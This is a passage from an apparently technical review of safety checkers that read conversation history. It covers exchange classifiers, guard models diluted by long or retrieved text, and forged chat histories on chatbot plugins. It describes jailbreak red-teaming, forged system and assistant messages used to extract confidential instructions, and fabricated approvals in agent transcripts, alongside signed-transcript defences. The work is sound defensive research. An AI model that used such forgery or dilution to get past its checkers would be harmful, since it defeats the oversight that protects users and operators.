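Both error rates fell with the history, which a change of threshold alone can't normally achieve, since a stricter threshold usually means fewer misses but more false alarms. In 168 of the harmless conversations, nothing looked suspicious. The detector wrongly blocked 48 of these from single messages and none with the history, though zero errors in 168 cases is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. The other 160 used toxic vocabulary for a harmless purpose, and wrong blocks there fell from 120 to 72.

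The reduction in false positives is the more reliable of the two results. Qiu and Li saved their detector at six stages of training, and the headline figures come from the last. At the first stage, it flagged every conversation with or without history. At the other five, history reduced the false-positive rate by 10 to 33 percentage points. Misses fell at three of those stages and rose at two. They also tested a conventional classifier, which flagged everything either way at five of the six stages. At the other stage, history cut its false-positive rate from 80% to 30% but raised its misses from none to about 2%.

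The design probably favours the detector somewhat when it sees the history. Qiu and Li set its threshold using complete requests, each written as a single prompt. Accumulated history resembles those prompts more than a lone message does, so a threshold chosen for single messages might have narrowed the gap. The harmful conversations in this dataset also split disguised requests across several messages, so single messages were bound to be hard to judge. The detector looked for harmful requests, whereas an output checker judges what the assistant is about to say or do. The experiment supports the claim that earlier messages contain useful information, but it doesn't measure how much they help with approvals such as "proceed".

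Tests of stateful checks can also go wrong if the harmful conversations differ from the harmless ones in something trivial. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations. In their version, every gradually escalating conversation had three user messages and every other conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. They built a replacement in which every conversation has eight user messages and each harmful one has a harmless twin on the same topic. GPT-4o-mini, given the full transcripts, separated the two groups perfectly. But these conversations came from templates, which may have left easy clues.

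A later test in the same paper used attacks written by people, mixed with harmless conversations of equal length from another source. Each checker's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork. Qwen3Guard, an open safety model from Alibaba, scored 0.997, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, though both had been nearly perfect on the generated conversations. Access to the history evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

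### Judging a reply together with the prompt

The best evidence from a system built for real use concerns a narrower change. Anthropic's original output classifier saw only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it with replies that looked innocent on their own and were harmful only in light of the request. The same reply could be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, so the classifier faced one input with two correct verdicts.

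Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the conversation. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring as the model writes, a batch of tokens at a time. To compare it with the older separate input and output classifiers, they set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They then paid people to attack both systems by looking for a single technique that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

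| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | about 19 | about 9 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Computing cost of the safeguard | 100% | 150% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the older system's vulnerability rate and about half its refusal rate on real traffic. Attackers found four techniques that got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own count. They found only one that worked as well against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

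The counts are small enough that, if the two systems were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The systems also differed in more than what they could see. The older system judged replies with a smaller model, while the exchange classifier used one the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, which accounts for the extra compute. They also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

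Even if we take the result at face value, the gain comes from seeing the reply with its context, which includes the latest prompt. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the latest prompt from the effect of earlier messages, so a stateless check that sees only the latest prompt and the reply might achieve some of the same gain.

Later versions still checked replies in context but used much less compute. In one, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. This system used 28% as much compute as the older system and had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. The version that Anthropic tested on live traffic in December 2025 replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity as it writes. It used 3.5% as much compute as the older system, refused 0.05% of real traffic and had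 one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. These figures show that checking every reply in context is practical for a company, but not that context itself takes little compute, because newer models and better engineering account for part of the saving.

### Checkers that still read only the latest message

Several widely available tools read only the latest message, by default or as an option. Most of them screen user messages rather than the assistant's output, but they miss the same context.

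Drupal, the open-source website software, has an AI module with built-in checks. One of them, the Regexp Guardrail, looks for a text pattern chosen by the site's owner. As of August 2026, it searched only the last chat message, according to Drupal's *Guardrails Overview*. Another check, described in Drupal's *Restrict to Topic Guardrail*, uses a language model to judge whether the user's message fits a list of allowed or forbidden topics. If the owner has set allowed topics, the message has to match at least one. If a customer answers a question about a product return with "yes, the blue one", the reply could fail this check because it doesn't mention returns.

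Project contributor abhisekmazumdar pointed out in a bug report that both checks receive the full history but use only the final message (*Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*). In the report's example, a user asks for something the rules forbid, then sends a harmless follow-up. If the check ran on every turn, it would have stopped the first message when it arrived. That message is still dangerous if the application leaves it in the history, because the assistant reads it on the next turn and the check does not.

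One proposed remedy is to scan every user message. Drupal's moderation check has an option for this, which is off by default, according to Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail*. It sends each message to the moderation service separately. That catches an old message that is bad by itself, but it can't catch harm that builds up across messages, because it is equivalent to taking the highest single-turn score in Mishra and colleagues' definition. It also can't connect a reply of "proceed" to the proposal it answers.

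Other tools leave the choice to the developer. Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard*, a plug-in for software that sits between applications and models, can examine either the latest message or the whole conversation. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that limits Amazon's guardrails to the latest user message, and its documentation cites speed and cost. If all messages are the same length, a checker that rereads the whole conversation at every turn reads 1 + 2 + … + n messages over n turns, or n(n + 1)/2. Over 20 turns, that is 210 messages instead of 20. Designers can reduce this work by storing the results of earlier processing, as Cunningham and colleagues do, or by keeping a running numerical summary of the conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues use such a summary and report a delay of 19 milliseconds per turn.

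As of November 2026, Amazon's relevance check still didn't support conversational use on Classic, its default tier. Developers have to choose the newer Standard tier explicitly, and AWS warns that an update that omits the tier setting returns the check to Classic. Standard is available only in some regions. Both tiers limit the query to 1,000 characters, so developers who want to include earlier messages have to select or shorten them.

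Amazon's other guardrails check every message by default, but if the developer marks certain passages, they check only those. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* suggests marking as a way to check just the most recent message. It also states that guardrails attached through this API don't evaluate tool results or the details of tool calls. In the repository example, they would check the assistant's proposal and the user's "proceed" but skip the deletion command, so they would treat versions A and B alike even with the whole conversation available. The developer would need to send the command to the guardrail separately as text to have it checked.

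## How a longer history can mislead a checker without an attacker

Real checkers, unlike ideal ones, can give worse verdicts when they receive more of the conversation. Experiments show that this happens even if all the added text is harmless. Some designers have responded by building detectors that don't read a long history as one block of text.

### Why extra information should never hurt an ideal checker

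The statisticians David Blackwell (early 1950s) and I. J. Good (1967) proved versions of a theorem that free extra information never raises the expected loss of a decision-maker who weighs evidence correctly.

The proof is short. Let x be what the checker already has, such as the latest message and the output, and let h be the earlier history. L(a) is the loss from verdict a, which is either "allow" or "block". Without the history, the lowest expected loss is

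min_a E[L(a) | x]

With the history, the checker can choose a different verdict for each h. Its best verdict for a given h does at least as well as any fixed verdict a:

min_b E[L(b) | x, h] ≤ E[L(a) | x, h]

Averaging both sides over all possible histories gives

E[ min_b E[L(b) | x, h] | x ] ≤ E[L(a) | x]

This is true for every a, including the verdict that was best without the history. The checker can still give that verdict, and it switches only when another verdict has a better expected result.

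The theorem holds on average, so an ideal checker can still be wrong in a single case where the history is misleading. It also assumes that nobody rewrites the history to influence the checker, and this assumption fails when there is an attacker.

The premise that the decision-maker weighs evidence correctly doesn't hold for real checkers. A language model produces "safe" or "unsafe" from patterns it learned in training, not by calculating expected losses, and irrelevant text can shift the result. Suppose an output has a 20% chance of being unacceptable and a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong block. Measured in wrong blocks, the expected loss is 0.8 for blocking and 2 for allowing, so the checker should block. Now suppose a long, harmless, unrelated passage is added, and the model's estimate drops to 5% while the true chance stays at 20%. Allowing then appears to have the lower expected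 loss (0.5 against 0.95), so the checker allows the output, and the true expected loss rises from 0.8 to 2. Huang and colleagues found a related weakness in assistants, which sometimes repeated mistakes from their own earlier replies.

### Harmless documents that change verdicts

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often harmless text changes a checker's verdict. It studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents related to a query and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A checker that receives the finished prompt also receives those documents.

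They tested five guard models. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose open models from OpenAI that the researchers turned into guards with a classification prompt. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and used a keyword search to find five Wikipedia passages for each. Each guard judged the queries with and without the passages as an input check. For the output check, it judged the same reply twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. Eight models wrote the 54,179 replies.

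The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changed:

flip rate = cases where the two verdicts differ / all cases

Calculating this measure doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it is easy to use on a large scale. But it counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike, so She and colleagues also counted how many flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

| | Input checks | Output checks |
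|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips that turned a right verdict wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 labelled by hand |

The right verdict for every input check was "unsafe", and the passages raised the average false-negative rate by about seven percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. The passages flipped 24% of its verdicts, and 90% of those flips were from right to wrong. For the output checks, the researchers labelled 30 flips per guard. If those are typical, the passages changed about 5.4% of all output verdicts from right to wrong and about 3% from wrong to right, which lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. The guards differed widely here too. Only a third of the flips sampled from Llama Guard 3 made its verdict wrong, so the passages may have helped it.

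On input checks, the passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe". She et al. repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries of the kind that guards tend to flag by mistake. About 14% of the input verdicts flipped, and two thirds of those flips corrected an error. Making a guard more lenient would similarly reduce false alarms and increase misses. On output checks, verdicts flipped in both directions. Of 200 hand-labelled flips, including 50 from the harmless queries, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe" and the rest went the other way, so no single change of threshold would undo them.

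Most of the effect appeared with a single passage. GPT-oss-20B's output flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and peaked at 15.5% with eight, while the other guards' rates rose by no more than 1.5 points as the number of passages grew. The first passage also added a standard instruction to answer from the documents, so the instruction may account for part of the effect. Random Wikipedia passages also flipped verdicts, though less often than relevant passages did for four of the five output guards.

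Neither remedy the researchers tried helped much. More reasoning effort lowered the flip rate of GPT-oss-120B by about half a point on input checks and 1.5 points on output checks. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. A prompt that told the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in all five output guards and three of the five input guards, but it increased the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the input guards.

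### From documents to dialogue

These results apply most directly to agents, whose histories are full of retrieved documents and tool results. In the experiment, the documents were in the user's message, and Anthropic's interface also puts tool results in messages labelled "user".

The study used documents that should have made no difference to the verdict, so every flip was a sign of instability. Earlier turns of a conversation differ from those documents because they have their own speaker labels and may contain the fact that decides the verdict. In the repository example, the verdict on version B should change once the checker can read the proposal to delete three branches, but a flip rate would count that change as a fault.

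A direct test would keep the latest message and the reply fixed, add harmless earlier turns and count how many of the checker's verdicts change. No test of exactly this kind seems to have been published, but two experiments are similar.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short pieces of unsafe text hidden in harmless Wikipedia text of up to 32,768 words. As a control, they filled the same length with copies of the unsafe text. The table gives the share of unsafe cases the guards caught.

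| Surrounding text | At 256 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the unsafe text | 85% | 68% |

The much smaller drop in the control suggests that dilution does more harm than length itself. The guards' verdicts on safe text hardly changed on average. In six guards whose internals the researchers examined, the unsafe text's share of attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. Hiding the filler from those guards raised the share of unsafe cases they caught from 48% to 70%. Part of the drop occurred because some guards failed to answer in the required format when the input was very long.

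She and colleagues found that documents after the first made little difference, but they added at most ten passages, and their template clearly marked the user's question. Chen and colleagues used far more text and varied the position of the unsafe part. A checker for a long coding session could face both conditions, depending on how the application lays out the transcript.

The other experiment used real conversation turns. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make the model begin its answer with "Sure", then compares that change with the pattern typical of unsafe requests. They gave the detector the user's messages from 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and 2,000 ordinary chats of similar length. The table gives the detector's score for ranking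 jailbreaks above ordinary chats, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the detector scored | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone, keeping the highest score | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| Three messages at a time, keeping the highest score | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| All messages together | 0.738 | 0.591 |

On Llama, more history made the detector worse, and the gap was wider in conversations with seven or more user messages, where it scored 0.862 on single messages and 0.741 on all of them together. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution by harmless turns. On Qwen, more history improved the results, though every setting performed close to chance. Qiu and Li's detector, which also read only user messages, blocked far fewer harmless conversations when it had the earlier messages. Whether history helps therefore depends on the detector, so a designer has to test the one being used.

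### Encoding each turn separately

One way to counter dilution is to split the history into chunks and run the guard on each. Chen and colleagues did this with long texts, choosing settings by length, and improved the average performance of six guards by 22%. But if "proceed" and the proposal it answers fall into different chunks, the guard can't connect them.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Zscaler, describes a detector that processes turns separately and then relates them to each other. A small language model encodes each turn by itself, up to 256 tokens, and produces a list of 768 numbers that summarises the turn and a similar list for every token. A second, smaller network then processes the turn summaries in order, with labels for position and speaker.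 It can also use the lists for individual tokens when a summary is too coarse.

The encodings of old turns don't change when a new turn arrives, so an application could store them and encode only the new one. The second network then runs again over the most recent 24 turns. Encoding turns separately also saves computation. A standard model that reads 24 full turns as one block compares 6,144 tokens with one another, or about 37.7 million pairs in each layer. Separate encoding reduces this to 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million pairs, and the second network adds comparatively little.

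The researchers tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.9394 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.8691 |
| Same turn encoder, summaries simply averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.5136 |

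The detector's lead over Claude partly reflects training. Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, many from the same collections as the test, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model. They removed conversations that overlapped between the training and test sets. The comparison with Llama doesn't establish that encoding turns separately works better than reading the whole history as one block, because Llama received only four turns. The comparison with averaged summaries is more informative, since it used the same kind of turn encoder. Relating the turns to each other caught 16.5 percentage points more of the jailbreaks than averaging did, and raised fewer false alarms. Averaging gives every turn equal weight, so harmless turns can outweigh a dangerous one.

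The researchers removed the assistant's final turn before asking for a verdict, so the detector judged the conversation only up to the last user message and wasn't tested as an output checker. In the repository example, it would receive the proposal and "proceed" but not the deletion command. The limit of 256 tokens per turn could also cut off a proposal that came at the end of a long message.

### Keeping running scores

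Another approach is to reduce the history to a few numbers. Mishra and colleagues, who defined the risk accumulation described in the previous section, propose three scores for it in their Conversational Risk Accumulation framework.

| Score | What the application keeps | What a new turn does |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A numerical representation of the user's opening goal | Compares the goal with a summary of the conversation so far |
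| Disclosure | A graph of people, organisations and places, and what the assistant has revealed about each | Adds newly revealed facts, weighted by sensitivity |
| Weakening refusals | Whether each recent reply was a refusal, over six turns by default | Fits a new trend line, and the score rises if refusals are becoming rarer |

Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two representations, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The disclosure score rises faster as a profile nears completion, because the framework squares the share of possible facts that the assistant has revealed. If the application tracks six facts about a person, revealing two of them counts as (2/6)², or 0.11, and revealing five counts as 0.69, before the weighting for sensitivity. After rescaling, the default formula is

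risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × weakening refusals

The application warns or intervenes when the risk passes a set threshold.

The formula performed badly, with a ranking score of 0.598 on 240 held-out conversations from the researchers' own benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini reading full transcripts scored 1.0. It did worst there on conversations about gathering personal information, scoring 0.159. The harmless versions discussed famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the software recognised more names in them than in the harmful versions, which used invented people, so the formula tended to rank the harmless conversations as riskier. In a separate test on real conversations with three user messages each, it scored 0.083 because ordinary chats changed topic more than the attacks did and so produced more drift.

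A learned version did much better. After each turn, it feeds eight numbers, including the three scores, into a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory. It scored 0.993 on the original benchmark but only 0.829 after the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates behind the conversations, so it had partly learned the templates' phrasing. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both versions. On the human-written attacks described in the previous section, a retuned variant scored 0.929, between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3.

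The variant performed poorly on kinds of attack that were not in its training data. After training on four kinds, it averaged 0.647 on the fifth, and it scored only 0.259 when the fifth was a harmful request split into innocent-looking pieces. Its false-alarm rate is unclear, because Mishra and colleagues report both 0% and 60% for the same settings on 1,000 ordinary chats.

The software isn't yet as fast as running scores could make it, because it recalculates them from the whole conversation at every turn. That took 73 milliseconds per turn with eight user messages and 1,743 milliseconds with 128. Llama Guard 3 processed an entire transcript with eight user messages in 84 milliseconds.

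### Checking the order of events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the history with a list of facts and checks that list against fixed rules. For each round (a user message and its reply), it records which of 15 possible facts are true. Six concern the user's message, such as whether it pursues a harmful goal or asks the assistant to continue. Seven concern the reply, such as whether it gives step-by-step detail or effectively refuses. The other two link the round to the earlier conversation. Hand-written text patterns in English and Chinese detect the facts without a language model, and the system keeps the passage that supports each one.

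Ten rules define a violation. Four apply within one round and six apply across two consecutive rounds. One of the six, in simplified form, is

F(harmful goal ∧ X(request to continue ∧ detailed help))

F means "in some round" and X means "in the next round". "Detailed help" requires substantive content and no effective refusal. All ten rules require evidence from the assistant's reply, so a user's harmful request can't trigger an alarm by itself.

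The software turns each rule into a small state machine. The one for this rule has three states:

- **Searching:** if the user states a harmful goal, the machine moves to "waiting".
- **Waiting:** if the user asks to continue in the next round and the reply gives detailed help, the machine moves to "violated". If not, it goes back to "searching", unless the user has stated a harmful goal again.
- **Violated:** the machine stays here.

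In live use, SpecGuard holds back the assistant's reply while it updates the machines, and releases the reply only if no rule has reached "violated". It updates them without rereading the transcript, so a long harmless history can't dilute an earlier fact. But a single unrelated round still resets this rule to "searching". The two facts about earlier conversation are meant to cover longer gaps, such as when the user refers back to a goal from several rounds before.

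The researchers tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three benchmarks, against four open guard models. Each guard judged every round separately, and a conversation counted as flagged if that guard flagged any round.

| Benchmark | SpecGuard F1 | Best guard model's F1 | SpecGuard F1 without the two-round rules | Harmless conversations SpecGuard flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.981 | 0.759 | 0.975 | 2.8% |
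| SafeDialBench, English | 0.942 | 0.652 | 0.899 | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 0.939 | 0.717 | 0.877 | 3.6% |

The guard models never received the earlier rounds, so their scores are little evidence of how SpecGuard compares with a checker that reads the full transcript. The fairest way to measure what the order of events adds is to compare SpecGuard with the version that used the same recorded facts but lacked the two-round rules. On the English benchmark, those rules caught 172 more harmful conversations and added 14 false alarms. Without them, SpecGuard still kept most of its lead over the guard models, so that lead must come largely from which facts it records and how it detects them. SpecGuard did slightly better in conversations of five or more rounds than in those of three or four.

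The proof shows that the state machines apply the rules correctly, but it takes the recorded facts as given. If a pattern misses an unusual phrasing, the rules work from an incomplete record. The 15 facts cover only harmful assistance, and none records what the assistant proposed or what the user approved. SpecGuard would therefore let through both versions of the branch deletion, and checking for consent would require a different set of facts.

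## How attackers can alter or plant text in the history

An attacker can use the history to mislead a checker in two ways. They can falsify the record by forging, changing, reordering or removing a turn, or they can get hostile text into an accurate record, for example by putting an instruction in a web page that the assistant later opens.

In the repository example, an attacker could either alter the history or plant text in it. If the attacker edits the stored proposal so that it covers every old branch, the user's "proceed" appears to approve version B. Alternatively, the attacker could write in the third party's file that the user has already agreed to a wider clean-up. The history would then record the file's contents correctly, but the checker might believe the false claim. Hostile text can also come from a tool result, the user, or an assistant message that repeats something the assistant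 has read. The label "assistant" is correct for such a message, even though someone else wrote the words.

### Why a language model is exposed to both

A simple program that compares the branch names in the command with those in the proposal would approve version B if someone had edited the proposal. Nothing in the third party's file could affect it, because it never reads the file. A checker built on a language model is vulnerable to both the edited proposal and text in the file. It receives the conversation, including the role labels, as one long text, so it cannot tell a true label from a false one. Any passage it reads can also influence its verdict.

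Planted text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible but misleading records into airline and retail conversations, such as a failed tool call or a call about a different customer's booking. The latest request and the correct next step stayed the same. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, then got wrong 32.1% of the decisions it had previously got right. When the inserted call used the right tool on the wrong target, the model copied the wrong target in 34.8% of cases, and special training cut this to 1.0%. Larger models in the same family did better, with accuracy falling by about 20 percentage points in the smallest model and 6 points in one with 32 billion parameters. These models were choosing actions rather than checking them, but a checker has to read the same kind of record.

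A checker is useful only if it tends to succeed where the assistant fails. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both fail) = P(assistant fails) × P(checker fails, given that the assistant has failed)

Suppose an attack fools the assistant 10% of the time and the checker 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of attempts. But if both models read the same hostile text, an attack that fools one is more likely to fool the other. If the checker fails in 60% of the cases where the assistant has failed, both fail in 6% of attempts, even though each model's overall failure rate is still 10%. Building the checker on the same model as the assistant probably makes joint failures even more likely.

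In a related argument that they call informal, Giovanny and colleagues point out that running a model on a suspicious prompt to decide whether it is safe exposes that model to the same attack. Such detectors can still be useful, but the argument implies that adding a second reader of the same text gives less protection than the two separate error rates suggest.

### Forged histories on public websites

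The largest study of false records concerns customer-service chatbots. Small businesses often add one to their website with a plugin, which passes messages between the visitor's browser and a commercial model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 of these plugins, used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, had the browser send the earlier conversation along with each new message and didn't check whether anyone had changed it. A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which normally contain the developer's instructions. None of the eight showed any sign of the forgery in the site owner's dashboard.

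The 8,000 sites all had the plugin's code, but not all had a working chatbot. The researchers checked 200 sites from their whole collection by hand and found a working chatbot on 125.

To measure how much forgery helps an attacker, researchers simulated a shop's sales assistant on 11 models and tried to make it write computer code, which was outside its job. They ran each combination ten times.

| Role under which the attacker's text appeared | Loose system prompt | Strict system prompt | Strict prompt that also forbids coding |
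|---|---|---|---|
| System (five OpenAI models only) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Assistant | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| User | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Kaya and colleagues summarise the advantage from forgery as three- to eightfold, though it varied with the attacker's goal. Attempts from the user role to misuse a tool that sends notifications already succeeded about 37% of the time, and a forged assistant message raised this to between 48% and 71%. The researchers also tested 300 live websites that used one of the plugins. Supporting a request for the chatbot's confidential instructions with a forged message raised the share of sites where it worked from 1% to more than half.

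Forgery is effective because companies train their models to give system messages more authority than user messages, and this training assumes that the labels are true. When an attacker changes the label, the model gives the attacker's text the authority of the developer's. A checker that took its history from the same browser would have the same problem, since a visitor could supply a conversation that never took place. Kaya and colleagues tested only chatbots, so the size of the effect on checkers is unknown.

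The researchers reported the weakness to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the makers of the most widely used plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved message handling to the server. The second most used plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts it. Its makers said some customers' workflows rely on changing messages. The other six plugins were still unfixed when the study appeared in November 2025. The seven plugins that remained vulnerable were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

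### Approvals that nobody gave

A visitor who forges a chatbot's history usually wants something the site forbids. In the repository example, the user has no reason to forge an approval, because they could order the deletion themselves. The threat there comes from others who can write to the record, such as an intruder in the database or another agent that shares the memory. It can also come from the assistant itself, if the transcript is a file the assistant can edit.

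Anthropic has closed some of these routes in Claude Code version 2.1.205, which came out on 8 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026). Anthropic's release notes list a new rule in auto mode that blocks tampering with session transcript files. They also list a change to the notifications that background tasks add to the conversation, which now state that no human input has occurred so that fabricated approvals in the transcript don't lead to actions.

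An earlier release fixed a more basic error. Claude Code had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other software) as if the user had typed them, according to the notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*. It now labels them as task notifications, and they can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode. The application itself had made the record false, without any attacker changing a stored message. Because the software blocks these approvals whatever the message contains, the fix is also stronger than a written notice, which helps only if the model takes it into account.

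### Linking each turn to the one before

The simplest protection against forged histories is to keep the history on the server and never accept it from the browser. Kaya and colleagues recommend this, as does Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), which notes that Copilot and ChatGPT already work this way. If the history must leave the server, both recommend that the server sign it with a secret key and check the signature when it returns. Microsoft adds that this is hard to enforce for open models, because people who run a model on their own computers can give it any input.

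One way to sign a history is with a message authentication code, a short value that a program computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the code and see whether it matches. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code for a new text, except by an absurdly lucky guess. To protect a whole conversation, the server can include the previous turn's code in the calculation of each new one:

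c_i = MAC(K, session, i, role_i, content_i, c_(i−1))

Here K is the secret key, "session" is the conversation's identifier, i is the turn's position, and c_0 is a fixed starting value. The server has to mark clearly where each field ends, or two different turns could produce the same input to the calculation.

Take a four-turn version of the repository conversation, in which the user changes their mind at the end:

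| Turn | Role | Content | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | "Tidy the repository." | c_1 |
| 2 | Assistant | "Shall I delete `login-fix`, `march-demo` and `css-test`?" | c_2 |
| 3 | User | "Proceed." | c_3 |
| 4 | User | "Wait, keep `march-demo`." | c_4 |

Before the checker reads the history, the server recomputes every code from the first turn onwards. An attacker who can change the history but doesn't have K would get these results:

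| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit turn 2 to propose deleting every old branch | c_2 doesn't match the content |
| Relabel turn 2 as a user message | c_2 doesn't match the role |
| Swap turns 2 and 3 | Their codes don't match their new positions |
| Remove turn 2 | "Proceed" moves to position 2, and c_3 doesn't match |
| Insert a forged user message | The attacker can't compute a code for it |
| Copy in "Proceed" from another conversation | Its code doesn't match the session |
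| Remove turn 4 | Every remaining code matches |

Each field blocks a different attack. Without the role, for instance, an attacker could make the assistant's question appear to come from the user, and a checker that trusts user messages would wrongly trust it. Without the session identifier, an attacker could replace an entire conversation with another genuine one.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar chain on logs of ten entries. It applied five kinds of tampering, including edits, reordering and deletion from the middle, 100 times each, and the chain detected all 500 cases. The cryptography guarantees this result if the program is correct, so the test mainly shows that the program worked correctly. The test did not include removing entries from the end.

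### Why the server must remember the latest code

Removing the end of a history is dangerous because later messages can withdraw permission. If an attacker removes turn 4 from the example, c_1, c_2 and c_3 remain valid, since each depends only on its own turn and earlier turns. The checker would treat the user's genuine "proceed" as their latest instruction and allow the assistant to delete `march-demo`.

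The server therefore has to remember c_4, the latest code in the session, and reject any history that ends with a different one. It needs to store only this one short value per conversation, even if the full text stays in the browser. The server also has to update the value as soon as it accepts a turn. Otherwise, an attacker could present the three-turn history before the update.

The latest code should be stored where people and programs with access to the history can't change it. In one experiment, Giovanny and colleagues let the attacker change both the history and the stored value that the system compared it with, and the system detected none of 20 attempts. The system used a plain hash, a short fingerprint of the text that anyone can compute without a key. A secret key would have stopped the attacker from computing a valid code for invented text. But the attacker could still have restored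 an old history together with its old code, and both would have been genuine.

Users can also change a conversation legitimately, by editing an earlier question or asking for a new reply, but a simple hash chain would treat either as tampering. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by storing each question and its answer as a unit that carries the hash of the unit before it. An edit starts a new branch and leaves the old one intact. The system combines the hashes at the ends of all the branches into one hash for the conversation, then combines the conversation hashes into one hash for the account, which both the user and the server sign. When a user deletes a conversation, a record of the deletion takes its place.

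Xing and colleagues designed the system for courts and auditors, who may not trust the company that holds the records. The user's devices therefore compare signed hashes to detect a server that gives them different histories, and they reject old updates that the server resends. For conversations with 21 kilobytes of text, the extra data increased storage by 0.9%. A company that runs both the server and the checker may not need all of this, but it would still need to know which branch is current. If the user said "proceed" and then edited their first request, the old approval would belong to an abandoned branch.

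A code made with the server's key shows that the server recorded a turn, but not that the right person sent it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) gives each user a secret key, and every message carries a code that covers the user, the session, a hash of the content, a random number and the time. By default, the system accepts a message only if its timestamp is within five minutes of the current time. Each tool call must then cite an authenticated message from the user, which expires after a set period. Text elsewhere in the conversation claiming that the owner approved an action doesn't authorize the agent to take it. In the repository example, this would prove that the user had recently written "proceed", but the code wouldn't cover the list of branches they were replying to.

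### How tamper detection performs in tests

Giovanny and colleagues compared eight families of defence in the same set of tests, published in November 2026. In the tests most relevant here, the researchers let a conversation run normally for four turns, then rewrote part of the stored history to include a false claim. The defence compared a hash of the history with the one stored after the previous turn, and restored the last good version if the two hashes differed.

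| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered histories, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | Detected 126 of 126 |
| Altered histories, GPT-5.4 Mini | Detected 126 of 126 |
| Unaltered histories, both models | Wrongly flagged 0 of 600 |
| Memory altered on its way between two agents, or after it arrived | Detected 40 of 40 |

The defence compares stored bytes and never uses the model, so the results were the same for both models and the wording of the false claim makes no difference. Four older defences against prompt injection, which look for suspicious text or separate instructions from data, caught only 10% of the altered histories. They also flagged 35% to 50% of harmless conversations, though these rates are rough because each defence was tested on only 20 such conversations.

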